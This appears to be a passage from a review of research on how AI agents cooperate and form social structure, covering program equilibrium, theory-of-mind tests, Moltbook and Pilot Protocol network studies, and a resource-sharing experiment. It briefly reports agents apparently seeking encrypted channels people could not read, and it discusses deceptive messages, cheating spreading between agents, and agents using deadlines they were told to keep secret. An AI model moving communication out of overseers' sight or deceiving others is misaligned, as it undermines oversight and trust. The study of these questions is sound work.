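With Press and Dyson's payoffs, both players earn 3. A player that submits any other program faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Without access to each other's code, each would do better to defect. Tennenholtz proved that, in games with any number of players, programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

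This program's weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

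A program could instead simulate its opponent. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program finishes. Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof in a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on the other's. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates". The argument that they cooperate goes as follows:

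1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable, and FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the logical system that they use can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. Taking "A and B" as P, the system can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and cooperates.

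The fourth step has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by the starting assumption P is then true. The system has now proved "if S is provable, then P is true", which is S itself. Since S is provable, so is P.

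The same argument does not lead to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, not in response to finding a proof.

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logical system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

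| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The 2016 paper on bounded agents proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, so this kind of cooperation does not require unlimited computing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average at that probability. The last run cooperates and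 each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate.

None of these agents has met its opponent before, and most will never meet it again. In Hinde's terms, they interact but have no relationship. Most of the cooperation in the earlier protocols depended on repeated dealings, whether through BitTorrent's slots or a pricing program's punishments. Agents can cooperate without that history if they can see reliably enough how the other makes its decisions.

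In practice, such a view is hard to get. Owners may keep their code secret, and when one program shows its code to another, there must be some assurance that it will run that same code. The problem is harder for language-model agents, since nobody can prove much about what a model with billions of parameters will do. However, a language model could write a short program to play on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests models in games of this kind.

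### Do language-model agents model their partners?

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a *false-belief* task. In one version, a girl puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box. To predict that she will look in the basket, a child has to separate what the girl believes from where the ball is. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that researchers have also designed new tests for language models, to assess their abilities more robustly. Familiar tests are unreliable because a model may have read many versions of them.

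A correct answer on such a test would still not show that an agent uses its model of others when it acts. In a study of repeated games published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a partner that alternated between two options. Both players gained by matching, but each preferred a different option. GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked what its partner would do next, but it mostly kept choosing its own preferred option in the game. When the researchers told it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too.

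Cooperation rates are weak evidence that agents model one another. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single prisoner's dilemmas, nearly twice the human rate. An agent could reach a high rate by cooperating with everyone, without modelling any of them. The title of *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) indicates that agents can also cooperate without adapting to one another in a *collective-risk dilemma*, where members of a group pay into a common fund and all risk losing what they kept if the total falls short.

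Researchers can also study the sequence of an agent's moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses machine learning to classify the strategies that language-model agents follow in repeated games, and cautions that the behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions. A classifier can identify tit-for-tat, for example, but that strategy only copies the partner's last move, so it remains at order zero.

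A sharper test would use two partners with identical records but different aims. Suppose both have cooperated ten times, but the agent knows that the second earns a bonus for defecting in the last round. An order-zero agent would treat the two alike, whereas an order-one agent would expect the second to defect in that round. If researchers then told the order-one agent that the bonus had been cancelled, it should change its behaviour towards the second partner before that partner moves again.

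Some experiments build modelling into the agent. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2025), Logan Cross and colleagues had a language model write several hypotheses about another agent's strategy. The program used each hypothesis to predict the other agent's next moves and gave more weight to the hypotheses that predicted well, much as de Weerd's agents adjust their confidence in each order. These agents outperformed earlier language-model agents in competitive, cooperative and mixed games. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) prompted language models to reason about the other player in the ultimatum game. This improved negotiation outcomes, although the most helpful order of modelling depended on whether the agent made or answered the offer.

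Both results show that explicit modelling can help when researchers supply the procedure, but they are weaker evidence about what language models do unprompted. A prompt to consider the other player may also work by suggesting fairness, so researchers need a comparison prompt of similar length that mentions fairness but doesn't include an instruction to predict the other player's behaviour.

Agents that reason more sometimes cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in a public goods game, where each player gains by keeping its money and the group gains when everyone contributes. Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than some ordinary models. Modelling the other players could explain this, because a player that correctly predicts that others will contribute anyway has a reason to free-ride. But these models may equally have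 calculated their own best payoff without considering the others' beliefs, so the result does not show that modelling other players caused the free-riding.

What an agent is told about its partner can affect its behavior before the partner has done anything. *The AI in the mirror* (2025) told language models that they were playing against another AI agent or against themselves, and their willingness to cooperate changed significantly. Tennenholtz's program also responds to its partner's identity, cooperating only with its own copy, but it checks by comparing the two programs' texts, while the language models relied on what the researchers told them.

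In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language-model agent can steer another's learning. Unlike the agents in the naming game, these agents updated their parameters as they played. Both ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. One was a naive learner that updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the *shaper*, updated only after 100 rounds, by which time its partner had updated five times. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could detect changes in its partner's play.

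Pairs of naive learners settled on mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game and two other competitive ones, shapers steered their partners into exploitable play. In two games whose rewards aligned the agents' interests more closely, shapers led their partners to coordinate, and both did better.

Unlike a LOLA learner, the shaper had no explicit description of its partner's goals or learning rule. It received rewards over a period long enough for its influence on the partner to increase them. Researchers could test whether it had formed something like a model of its partner by pairing the trained shaper with one that learned at a different speed or had different rewards. The shaper would probably fail if it had only learned a habit suited to one kind of partner, but it might adjust if it had a model.

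### Promises, lies and reputations

Modelling lets an agent judge a promise without a record of promises kept. Suppose B sends A the message "I will cooperate" before a single prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs. An order-zero A can only check how often such messages have been true. An order-one A can work out that, if A cooperates, B would earn 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, and so discount the message. An order-two B can foresee this and propose that each agent put down a deposit of 3, to be lost if that agent defects. Defecting then earns 2 if the other agent cooperates and −2 if it defects, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, so each agent can believe the other's promise even if they have never met.

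An agent that can predict how a message will change another agent's beliefs can deliberately mislead it with a false message. But an agent can also send false messages without modelling the receiver. If it has found by trial and error that a certain message brings rewards, it may keep sending that message whether or not it is true. Researchers can tell these cases apart by letting the receiver see the facts for itself. An agent that models the receiver then has no reason to lie, because the lie cannot work, while one that has only learned the habit will probably send the message anyway.

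Reputation raises the same question with a third agent involved. Agent A might help B because C is watching and will interact with A later. A could have learned from past rewards to help whenever it is being watched. But if A models C, it should also treat watchers differently the first time it meets them, helping B in front of an agent that will later choose partners but not in front of one that is about to leave the network.

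Much social structure forms without agents modeling one another. BitTorrent peers sort themselves into classes, agents in the naming game settle on a shared word, and pricing programs punish price cuts, all without estimating what others believe. Even an extortion strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs only a memory of the last round and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

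## Have networks of language-model agents formed social structure?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a large public record of language-model agents interacting outside the laboratory. The record shows heavy traffic, a few very prominent accounts and what look like tight clusters of agents. It contains much less evidence of relationships in Hinde's sense, in which past interactions affect later ones. The best evidence of such relationships comes from a closed experiment with fifty agents.

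### A forum for agents

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote, follow one another and create topic communities called "submolts". People may read the site but officially cannot post. During the site's first week, Fortune (2026) reported alarm over agents that appeared to seek encrypted channels that people could not read.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent takes part:

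1. It receives a Moltbook "skill", a text file of instructions.
2. It registers, and a person confirms the registration by email and with a post on X.
3. The skill tells it to add Moltbook to its *heartbeat*, a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default.
4. At each heartbeat, it downloads Moltbook's current instructions and follows them. It reads the feed, perhaps comments, perhaps posts, and moves on.

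Moltbook's operators can therefore change the behaviour of much of the population by editing one file.

Moltbook's own count of registered agents reached 2.6 million by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counts only about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time.

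Many of the posts are not conversation. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that 96% of new posts on 9 February were machine-readable orders for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Their first month of data contained about 597,000 such orders, 57% of all posts. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) covered a longer period but removed fewer posts from automated channels (449,161), so its "conversational" sample probably still contains some of these orders.

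A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by half after the operators redesigned the heartbeat instructions in March. They cite a Reuters report that Meta had acquired Moltbook by April.

### Hubs and clusters

Li, Ma and colleagues mapped who answered whom in roughly the first week. Their network has 22,021 agents and 209,504 links. Half the agents had five links or fewer, while one had 16,879. In a core of 140 agents, each was linked to at least 49 of the others. The average clustering coefficient was 0.542, 670 times that of a random network of the same size. The researchers suggest that these features show emergent social dynamics like those of human communities.

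One very active account could produce much of that clustering. If its 16,879 links went to different agents, it had dealt with about 77% of the network. An agent with five contacts, including this account, has ten pairs of contacts, four of which include the account. If each of the other four contacts has a 77% chance of a link to the account, about three of the ten pairs are linked, even if those four have never dealt with one another. The agent's clustering coefficient is then about 0.3, compared with less than 0.001 for the random network.

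Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used a null model that allows for such accounts. They repeatedly rewired the network of 17,417 agents while keeping the number of links that each agent sent and received. The real network still had more clustering than the rewired ones, and more of its links fell inside groups. Yet almost every pattern of links among three agents, including the triangle, was rarer than in the rewired networks. Both results can hold because their clustering coefficient is a ratio of triangles to connected triples, so it can be higher even when triangles are rarer, provided that chains of three are rarer by a larger proportion.

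This null model leaves out time, however. An agent that visited only on 30 January could comment only on what its feed showed that day, alongside other agents active then. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. A stricter null model would swap comments only between posts that were new in the same hour and community, much as biologists swap only animals seen in the same place. If the clustering disappeared under this stricter model, the feed would be enough to explain it.

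Moltbook's communities appear more distinct in topic when researchers study agents' descriptions than when they study posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an early study by Lin and colleagues, which covered more than 150,000 agents and used descriptions that agents had written. It found thematic communities on subjects from finance to AI identity. When Zerhoudi's team examined the posts instead, they found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Some of the largest communities did keep to their subject. In "philosophy", for example, 73% of posts in Li, Ma and colleagues' data concerned consciousness and identity. But 70% of all posts went to a single general community.

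*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) examines groups rather than pairs among 174,458 agents on Moltbook. Almost 97% of the groups had three or more members, a larger share than in any of five human networks. The groups also overlapped less than those in the human networks. Agents gathered around posts by prominent accounts but mostly did not interact with one another there.

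The same concentration makes the network fragile, at least in theory. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) studied 39,924 accounts and found that a core of 0.9% of them, about 360, held much of the network together. Removing the best-connected accounts did far more damage than removing random ones, especially when the removed accounts were those that had commented on the most others. One account had written 120,969 comments. If a moderator deleted an account like that, the remaining agents could still find one another through the feed. Its loss would matter more if information had to pass through it, but comment counts cannot show whether that is the case.

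A hub must also last to count as social structure. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that influence was short-lived and no account remained dominant. This is compatible with the hubs found in the other studies, because a network can have hubs every day even if different accounts fill that role over time.

### Agents that seldom answer

Reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions. The studies agree that it was low, although their figures differ by a factor of twelve:

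| Study | Sample | What counts as contact | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 22,021 agents, first week | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 post authors, 40 days | Interactions between agents | 3.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents, one month | Comments between a pair of agents | 2.9% |
| Ning Li | 22,620 agents, two weeks | Comments on posts only | 1.1% |

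The first figure is higher partly because an author who replies to a commenter counts as returning the contact. Missing data lowers the last figure. Ning Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of the comments on the site. When two agents have each commented once on the other's posts, a partial collection will often contain only one of the comments.

The same studies give benchmarks between 20% and 60% for human platforms, although some of these count mutual follows rather than comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook directly with Reddit and also found far more two-way exchange on Reddit. Agents therefore probably do reciprocate less than people, but how much less is uncertain.

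Conversations were shallow too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, whereas people who post on Reddit take part in roughly 30–40% of theirs. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Agents also talked about one another less than people did. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* compared Moltbook with six boards on PTT, a Taiwanese forum, and found that every board had a higher rate of gossip than even the highest estimate for Moltbook. Without gossip, agents have few ways to learn the reputation of an agent they have never met.

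Much of this may come from the checklist in the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi's team recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and identified six changes. New rate limits and content filters altered behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until the operators made it an explicit step. If a checklist tells agents to read the feed, comment and move on, they will seldom return to a conversation, whatever their models can do. The team compared behaviour before and after the changes, without a control group, but the results suggest that the instructions are a cause, which a map of the network would not show.

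The studies disagree about whether the agents could remember one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that agents had no lasting memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory. Both may be right about different agents, because owners set them up differently. One agent posted that it must "wake up with no memories and check my own diary", and an agent like this has no basis for a relationship with anyone its diary leaves out.

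### Did the agents change one another?

Li, Li and Zhou define *AI socialization* as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have occurred anyway. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared posts over time. The average meaning of a day's posts soon stopped changing, while individual posts remained very different from one another. The average of tens of thousands of unrelated posts would also barely move, so the stable average does not need a social explanation. More tellingly, community feedback and interactions with other agents had little effect on what individual agents wrote next.

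Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about feedback. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share tended to be above one half for popular agents, which the researchers interpret as a response to reward.

But an agent could have a share of 0.8 without responding to upvotes. If it posts once a day for ten days whatever happens, and its second post does best because the site is busiest that day, eight of its ten posts come after its most popular one. To rule this out, researchers could compare an agent's posting rate just before and after a popular post with the rates of similar agents whose posts went unnoticed on the same day.

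Feng and colleagues provide a good example of a null model in their study of *personas*, agents' descriptions of themselves. They measured how closely each post matched its author's persona, then did the same with posts assigned to random agents. Of the random pairings, 5% passed a similarity threshold. Of the real pairings, 5.8% of posts passed it, barely more than expected by chance, as did 11% of comments.

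Researchers also looked for norms. When mbc-20 orders flooded the site, agents in other communities wrote 886 distinct posts about them. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one about "mint spam" and "zero actual conversations". This meets half of the definition of a norm, since agents described conduct as wrong, but there is little sign that they penalized it. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received even one downvote. The agents may also have learned from human writing to complain about spam.

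### Who was writing?

Some of Moltbook's most famous posts announced a crustacean religion, called for the end of humanity or claimed consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post written after the first weekend, suggested asking whether such posts have real causes and effects. For example, if an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, did its owner give it that work?

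Ning Li tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. The method assumes that an agent on a heartbeat posts at regular intervals and that a person who tells it to post disturbs the rhythm. It uses the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. Ning Li classified 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times:

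| Coefficient of variation | Interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

An agent can post irregularly without human involvement. If it checks the site every 30 minutes and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at one check in ten has a coefficient of 0.95. To be classified as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three checks in four.

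The breach also complicates this measure, because the shutdown left a 48-hour gap in posting. Unless the calculation leaves that gap out, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for two weeks would have a coefficient of 1.1 and count as human-influenced. In two shorter periods after the restart, which contain no such gap, 48% and then 39% of agents were classified as autonomous. But short periods can make agents look more regular than they are, so the true share is uncertain.

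Ning Li checked the method mainly against the restart, when owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular posters had more attentive owners, though those owners did not necessarily write the posts.

Ning Li also traced six widespread themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence that people started the themes, because only four of the first authors had a usable timing record, and three of those records were irregular and one was unclear. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). There is better evidence that the phrase "my human" came from people, because Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they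 had "helped your human with today".

Direct evidence of human involvement is stronger than the evidence from timing. Ning Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a flaw let people post as any agent. Li also cites a researcher who traced several widely shared screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script.

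Other signs of human influence need more careful interpretation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* reports that 35.2% of agents with profiles had verified X accounts attached, and takes this to indicate human operators. But registering an agent requires a person to post on X, so a linked account identifies the agent's owner, not who writes its posts. Owners can also shape posts without dictating them. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which studies how owners keep their agents' posts novel, one agent described Moltbook as the place for "things I can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop", a subject its owner had presumably given it.

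### The trust network on Pilot Protocol

Pilot Protocol is software that gives agents addresses and encrypted connections. Two agents can communicate only after both accept a "trust" link. In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, Calin (2026) analysed these links among all 626 agents that were on the network on 11 February. Calin works for Vulture Labs, which develops and operates Pilot Protocol.

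Calin argues that the agents, most of them running OpenClaw, found and installed the software themselves, then formed a society that nobody designed. But people set up some of the agents for testing or research, and Calin acknowledges that the records do not distinguish these from the rest, so the data are not enough to confirm how the agents arrived.

The list of links has 1,968 entries, of which 401 connect an agent to itself. That leaves 1,567. Each link has two ends, so the mean degree is

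2 × 1,567 / 626 = 5.0

The paper's abstract gives 6.3, a figure that counts each self-link twice. In a random network of this size and density, the chance that any two agents are linked is 5.0/625, or 0.008, and this is also the expected clustering coefficient. The real coefficient is 0.373, so

0.373 / 0.008 ≈ 47

Calin presents this 47-fold excess as a sign that agents form tightly knit groups. But Calin also reports that many links join agents with neighbouring addresses. The network assigns addresses in order, so neighbours registered at about the same time.

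The following comparison is this reference's own and does not appear in Calin's paper. Arrange 626 agents in a ring in order of registration, and link each one to its four nearest registrants, two on either side. No agent chooses anything. Agent 10, for example, has links to 8, 9, 11 and 12, which form six pairs:

| Pair | Places apart | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 9 and 11 | 2 | Yes |
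| 11 and 12 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 and 11 | 3 | No |
| 9 and 12 | 3 | No |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | No |

Three of the six pairs are linked, so agent 10 has a clustering coefficient of 0.5, as does every other agent. A random network with the ring's mean degree of 4 would have a coefficient of 4/625, or 0.0064. The ring's clustering is therefore 78 times that of the random network, a larger ratio than on Pilot Protocol.

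The ring can also come close to the real figure. If one link in eleven goes to a random agent instead, the coefficient falls to about 0.5 × (10/11)³, or 0.38, because a triangle remains only if all three of its links do.

Installation scripts could have the same effect. Calin mentions them as one possible reason why 64% of agents trust themselves, since a script might link an agent to every address on a list that includes its own. If agents joined in batches of six and a script linked everyone in each batch, the mean degree would be 5 and the clustering coefficient would be 1.

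A random network is therefore the wrong null model. Comparing the real network with it shows only that the links are not random, which was already clear from the neighbouring addresses. A better null model would keep each agent's degree and the frequency of links between neighbouring addresses. Researchers could then test whether the real network is more clustered than this model.

A ring has no hubs or isolated agents, so it cannot explain why one Pilot agent had 39 links, counting any link to itself, and 66 agents had none to others. But the hubs are not clear evidence of social choice. The second-largest describes its job as onboarding, setup and support, so newcomers may link to it as part of joining. Three of the ten largest have consecutive addresses (999, 1000 and 1001 in decimal), which would happen about once in 500 cases if hubs were scattered at random among 626 consecutive addresses.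 One possible explanation is a shared owner or script.

Two other findings are little evidence of relationships between agents. Calin's "functional clusters" are groups of similar job descriptions, and the paper doesn't establish whether agents with similar jobs trust one another. Calin also treats the roughly 238 requests per agent to the network's registry as evidence of active participation. But agents automatically signal every 30 seconds that they are online, which would produce 238 requests in about two hours.

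### The same fifty agents, ten times

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* by building a closed network of fifty agents. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. The agents could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, but had no assigned goal and no owners to prompt them. The researchers ran the network ten times from the same starting point, for 700 hours in all.

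At first, agents contacted many others. Most pairs then stopped talking, but a few continued. Alisch and colleagues call a pair *sustained* once it has stayed in contact for seven hours in a row. About 82% of links in private messages were two-way, so language-model agents can hold two-way exchanges when the setting supports them.

Some of the same sustained pairs formed in several worlds. To check whether a few sociable agents could explain this, the researchers shuffled the pairs while keeping each agent's number of sustained partners the same. The same pairs recurred more often in the real worlds than in the shuffled ones. This is better evidence of structure than any snapshot of Moltbook, because it tracks particular pairs and compares them with a suitable null model.

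The result also has limits. The effect appeared with one combination of model and personas, and the other combinations did not exceed the null model. The pairs were short-lived by human standards. A sustained pair had about an 81% chance of remaining in contact from one hour to the next, so it lasted about five hours on average. If the same pair forms repeatedly from the same start, the cause is probably something the two agents already had rather than the history they shared.

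The longer a pair had been talking, the more likely it was to continue, with the chance levelling off near 90%. This could mean that bonds grew stronger, or that weaker pairs dropped out while each pair's chance of continuing stayed the same. Suppose half of all pairs always have a 90% chance of continuing and the other half always have a 30% chance. The average chance is 60% in the first hour, 75% among the pairs that reach the second, and 84% among those that reach the third.

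Pairs of agents whose first exchanges expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to last. However, knowing this did not improve predictions that already accounted for how much a pair talked, and the pattern did not hold in ten worlds that ran on a different model, Llama 4 Scout. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs lasted.

Alisch and colleagues also transferred memories between agents. When an agent was given another agent's memories, its measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than when it was given the other agent's persona. An agent's recorded past therefore affects its later behaviour, which is a precondition for relationships. The test does not show that an agent treats a particular partner differently because of their shared past, since the transfer replaced all of the agent's memories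 at once.

### Four tests for social structure

Researchers could answer the question more directly with four kinds of evidence:

- The time at which each link formed. If two agents link up after both have dealt with a third, the third may have brought them together. If all three links appear within a second of registration, a script is more likely.
- A null model that keeps whatever the designers and the feed already explain, such as activity, registration order and the posts available at the time. To measure influence, *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) records how far an agent's neighbours follow its latest change of belief. It then subtracts the average for equally many neighbours in twenty rewired networks.
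- A run without human prompts. Researchers could copy the agents into a closed forum with the same checklist and no messages from owners, then repeat the run with a different checklist. Patterns that appear only under one checklist belong to its design.
- A change to one shared past. Researchers could delete an agent's memories of a single partner, leave the rest intact, and let the two meet again. As a control, they would delete equally many memories of an agent it is not about to meet. If only the first deletion changes how it treats the partner, the two had a relationship.

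## Do more capable agents build norms and institutions?

In one 2026 experiment, agents running several of the newest large models made their own rules for sharing a computer, cited those rules as precedents, and sometimes gave up an advantage to keep a promise. Agents running smaller models, or an older large one, did almost none of this. The experiment provides the most direct evidence so far that more capable agents build institutions, although that evidence consists mainly of what the agents wrote. In other experiments from the same year, agents voted down rules that would have saved their group, and cheating spread from one agent to another.

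### Five agents and one computer

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, gave each of five coding agents a different program to rebuild without its source code. An agent had to run the original program to learn what it did, and all running and testing took place on one shared computer that served one agent at a time. Each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid with, and faced up to four tasks in a row. To get time on the computer, the agents went through four steps:

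1. Each agent declares which place in the queue it wants, for how many seconds (at most 300), and what it will pay.
2. It explains its request to the others.
3. It may exchange private messages with any of them.
4. It casts a ballot that ranks everyone, and a scheduler turns the ballots into a queue.

Every agent that got a place paid the amount it had bid. An agent's deadline clock stopped while it negotiated but ran while it waited in the queue. Agents had instructions to rank one another mainly by price and to keep their remaining time and credits secret.

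Kumar and colleagues count a lasting rule, norm or commitment as an *emergent institution* only if the agents devised it themselves. Ranking by price doesn't count, because the researchers supplied that rule.

One group of agents, running the model Kimi K3, shows what does count. These agents often bid the same amount, so price could not decide between them. They settled on a series of tie-breaks: the shorter request goes first, then the tighter deadline, then seniority. In round 31, two of them each bid 1,000:

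| Agent | Time requested | Time left before its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 2 | 150 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Worker 5 | 120 seconds | about 225 seconds |

The first tie-break favoured worker 5. Worker 2 objected that this would waste time. If worker 5 went first, it would use 120 seconds and leave worker 2 only 32, a total of 152. If worker 2 went first, it would use 150 seconds and leave worker 5 about 75, a total of 225. Worker 5 replied that worker 2 had won a tie by the same rule in round 19 and worker 5 had accepted the loss. Two other agents had already applied the rule in worker 5's favour.

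This rule remained in use after the situation that led to it had ended, and agents defended it by citing precedent even when it was inefficient. The second tie-break also relied on deadlines that the agents were supposed to keep secret.

Agents sometimes overrode the price rule as well. In a group running GLM-5.2, the highest bidder gave up first place to an agent that needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 left. The bidder cited a principle of protecting agents close to their deadlines, which it had followed two rounds earlier.

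### Which models made institutions?

To measure such behaviour, Kumar and colleagues had a language model sort the negotiations into more than 30 types, then cut and merged these by hand to reach 21. Ten of the types count as institutional. Seven of those concern particular partners, such as repaying a favour or forming a coalition, and Kumar and colleagues call them *relational*. The other three, such as making a rule, apply to the whole group. Three language models then labelled the rounds. The study covers eight models and more than 1,500 *trajectories*, the records of agents at work. The table gives the percentage of rounds that contained each behaviour, and a dash means none:

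| Model | Reciprocity | Forming a coalition | Protecting a reputation | Making a rule | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | – | – | 15 |

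The last three are smaller, cheaper models. All eight used ordinary scheduling conventions such as putting the shortest job first, but only the top four regularly made deals with particular partners.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that relational behaviour appears mainly in recent frontier models. But their evidence from comparing generations of large models is limited, because Kimi K2.6 is the only older one that lacks the behaviour. Kimi K3 followed it by about three months and is more than twice as large, so either its size or its training could explain the change. Both GLM models are smaller than Kimi K3 but formed more coalitions, so size alone does not explain how the models rank on coalition forming.

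Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reciprocity or concern for reputation and formed no coalitions, though it used a wider range of strategies. It also sent few private messages. In the first task, at least one agent sent a private message in 13% of Luna's rounds, compared with 62% of GLM-5.3's. The low rate of private messaging may be a cause or a result of the lack of coalitions.

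### Memory, money and exclusion

With memory of earlier rounds, GLM-5.3 agents showed reciprocity in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%. Without it, both figures fell to zero, as did loyalty to a coalition and concern for reputation. Memory must matter, because an agent cannot repay a favour it has no record of. But the instructions exaggerated the contrast, because the researchers told agents without memory not to claim or imply that anybody had said anything earlier, which ruled out citing a past deal.

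The memory design also favoured institutions, because the language model that summarised old rounds was told to preserve any promise about a future round and any tie-break rule the group had agreed on. A fairer test would compare this summary with one of the same length that kept the bids and results but dropped the promises.

Relationships weakened over a run as agents began to outbid one another. The median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3 between the first and last quarters of a run. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their own design contributed. After each task, a language model wrote the agent a report with instructions to abandon any strategy that had not led to a finished program. No model finished a program in its first task, so those instructions would have applied to every strategy the agents had tried, including cooperation.

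Rules lasted better in the version of the experiment where agents could revise their bids during a negotiation. The share of the record in which these agents made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. With fixed bids, it fell from 48% to 37%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents gained little from repeated revision, so they came to prefer settled rules.

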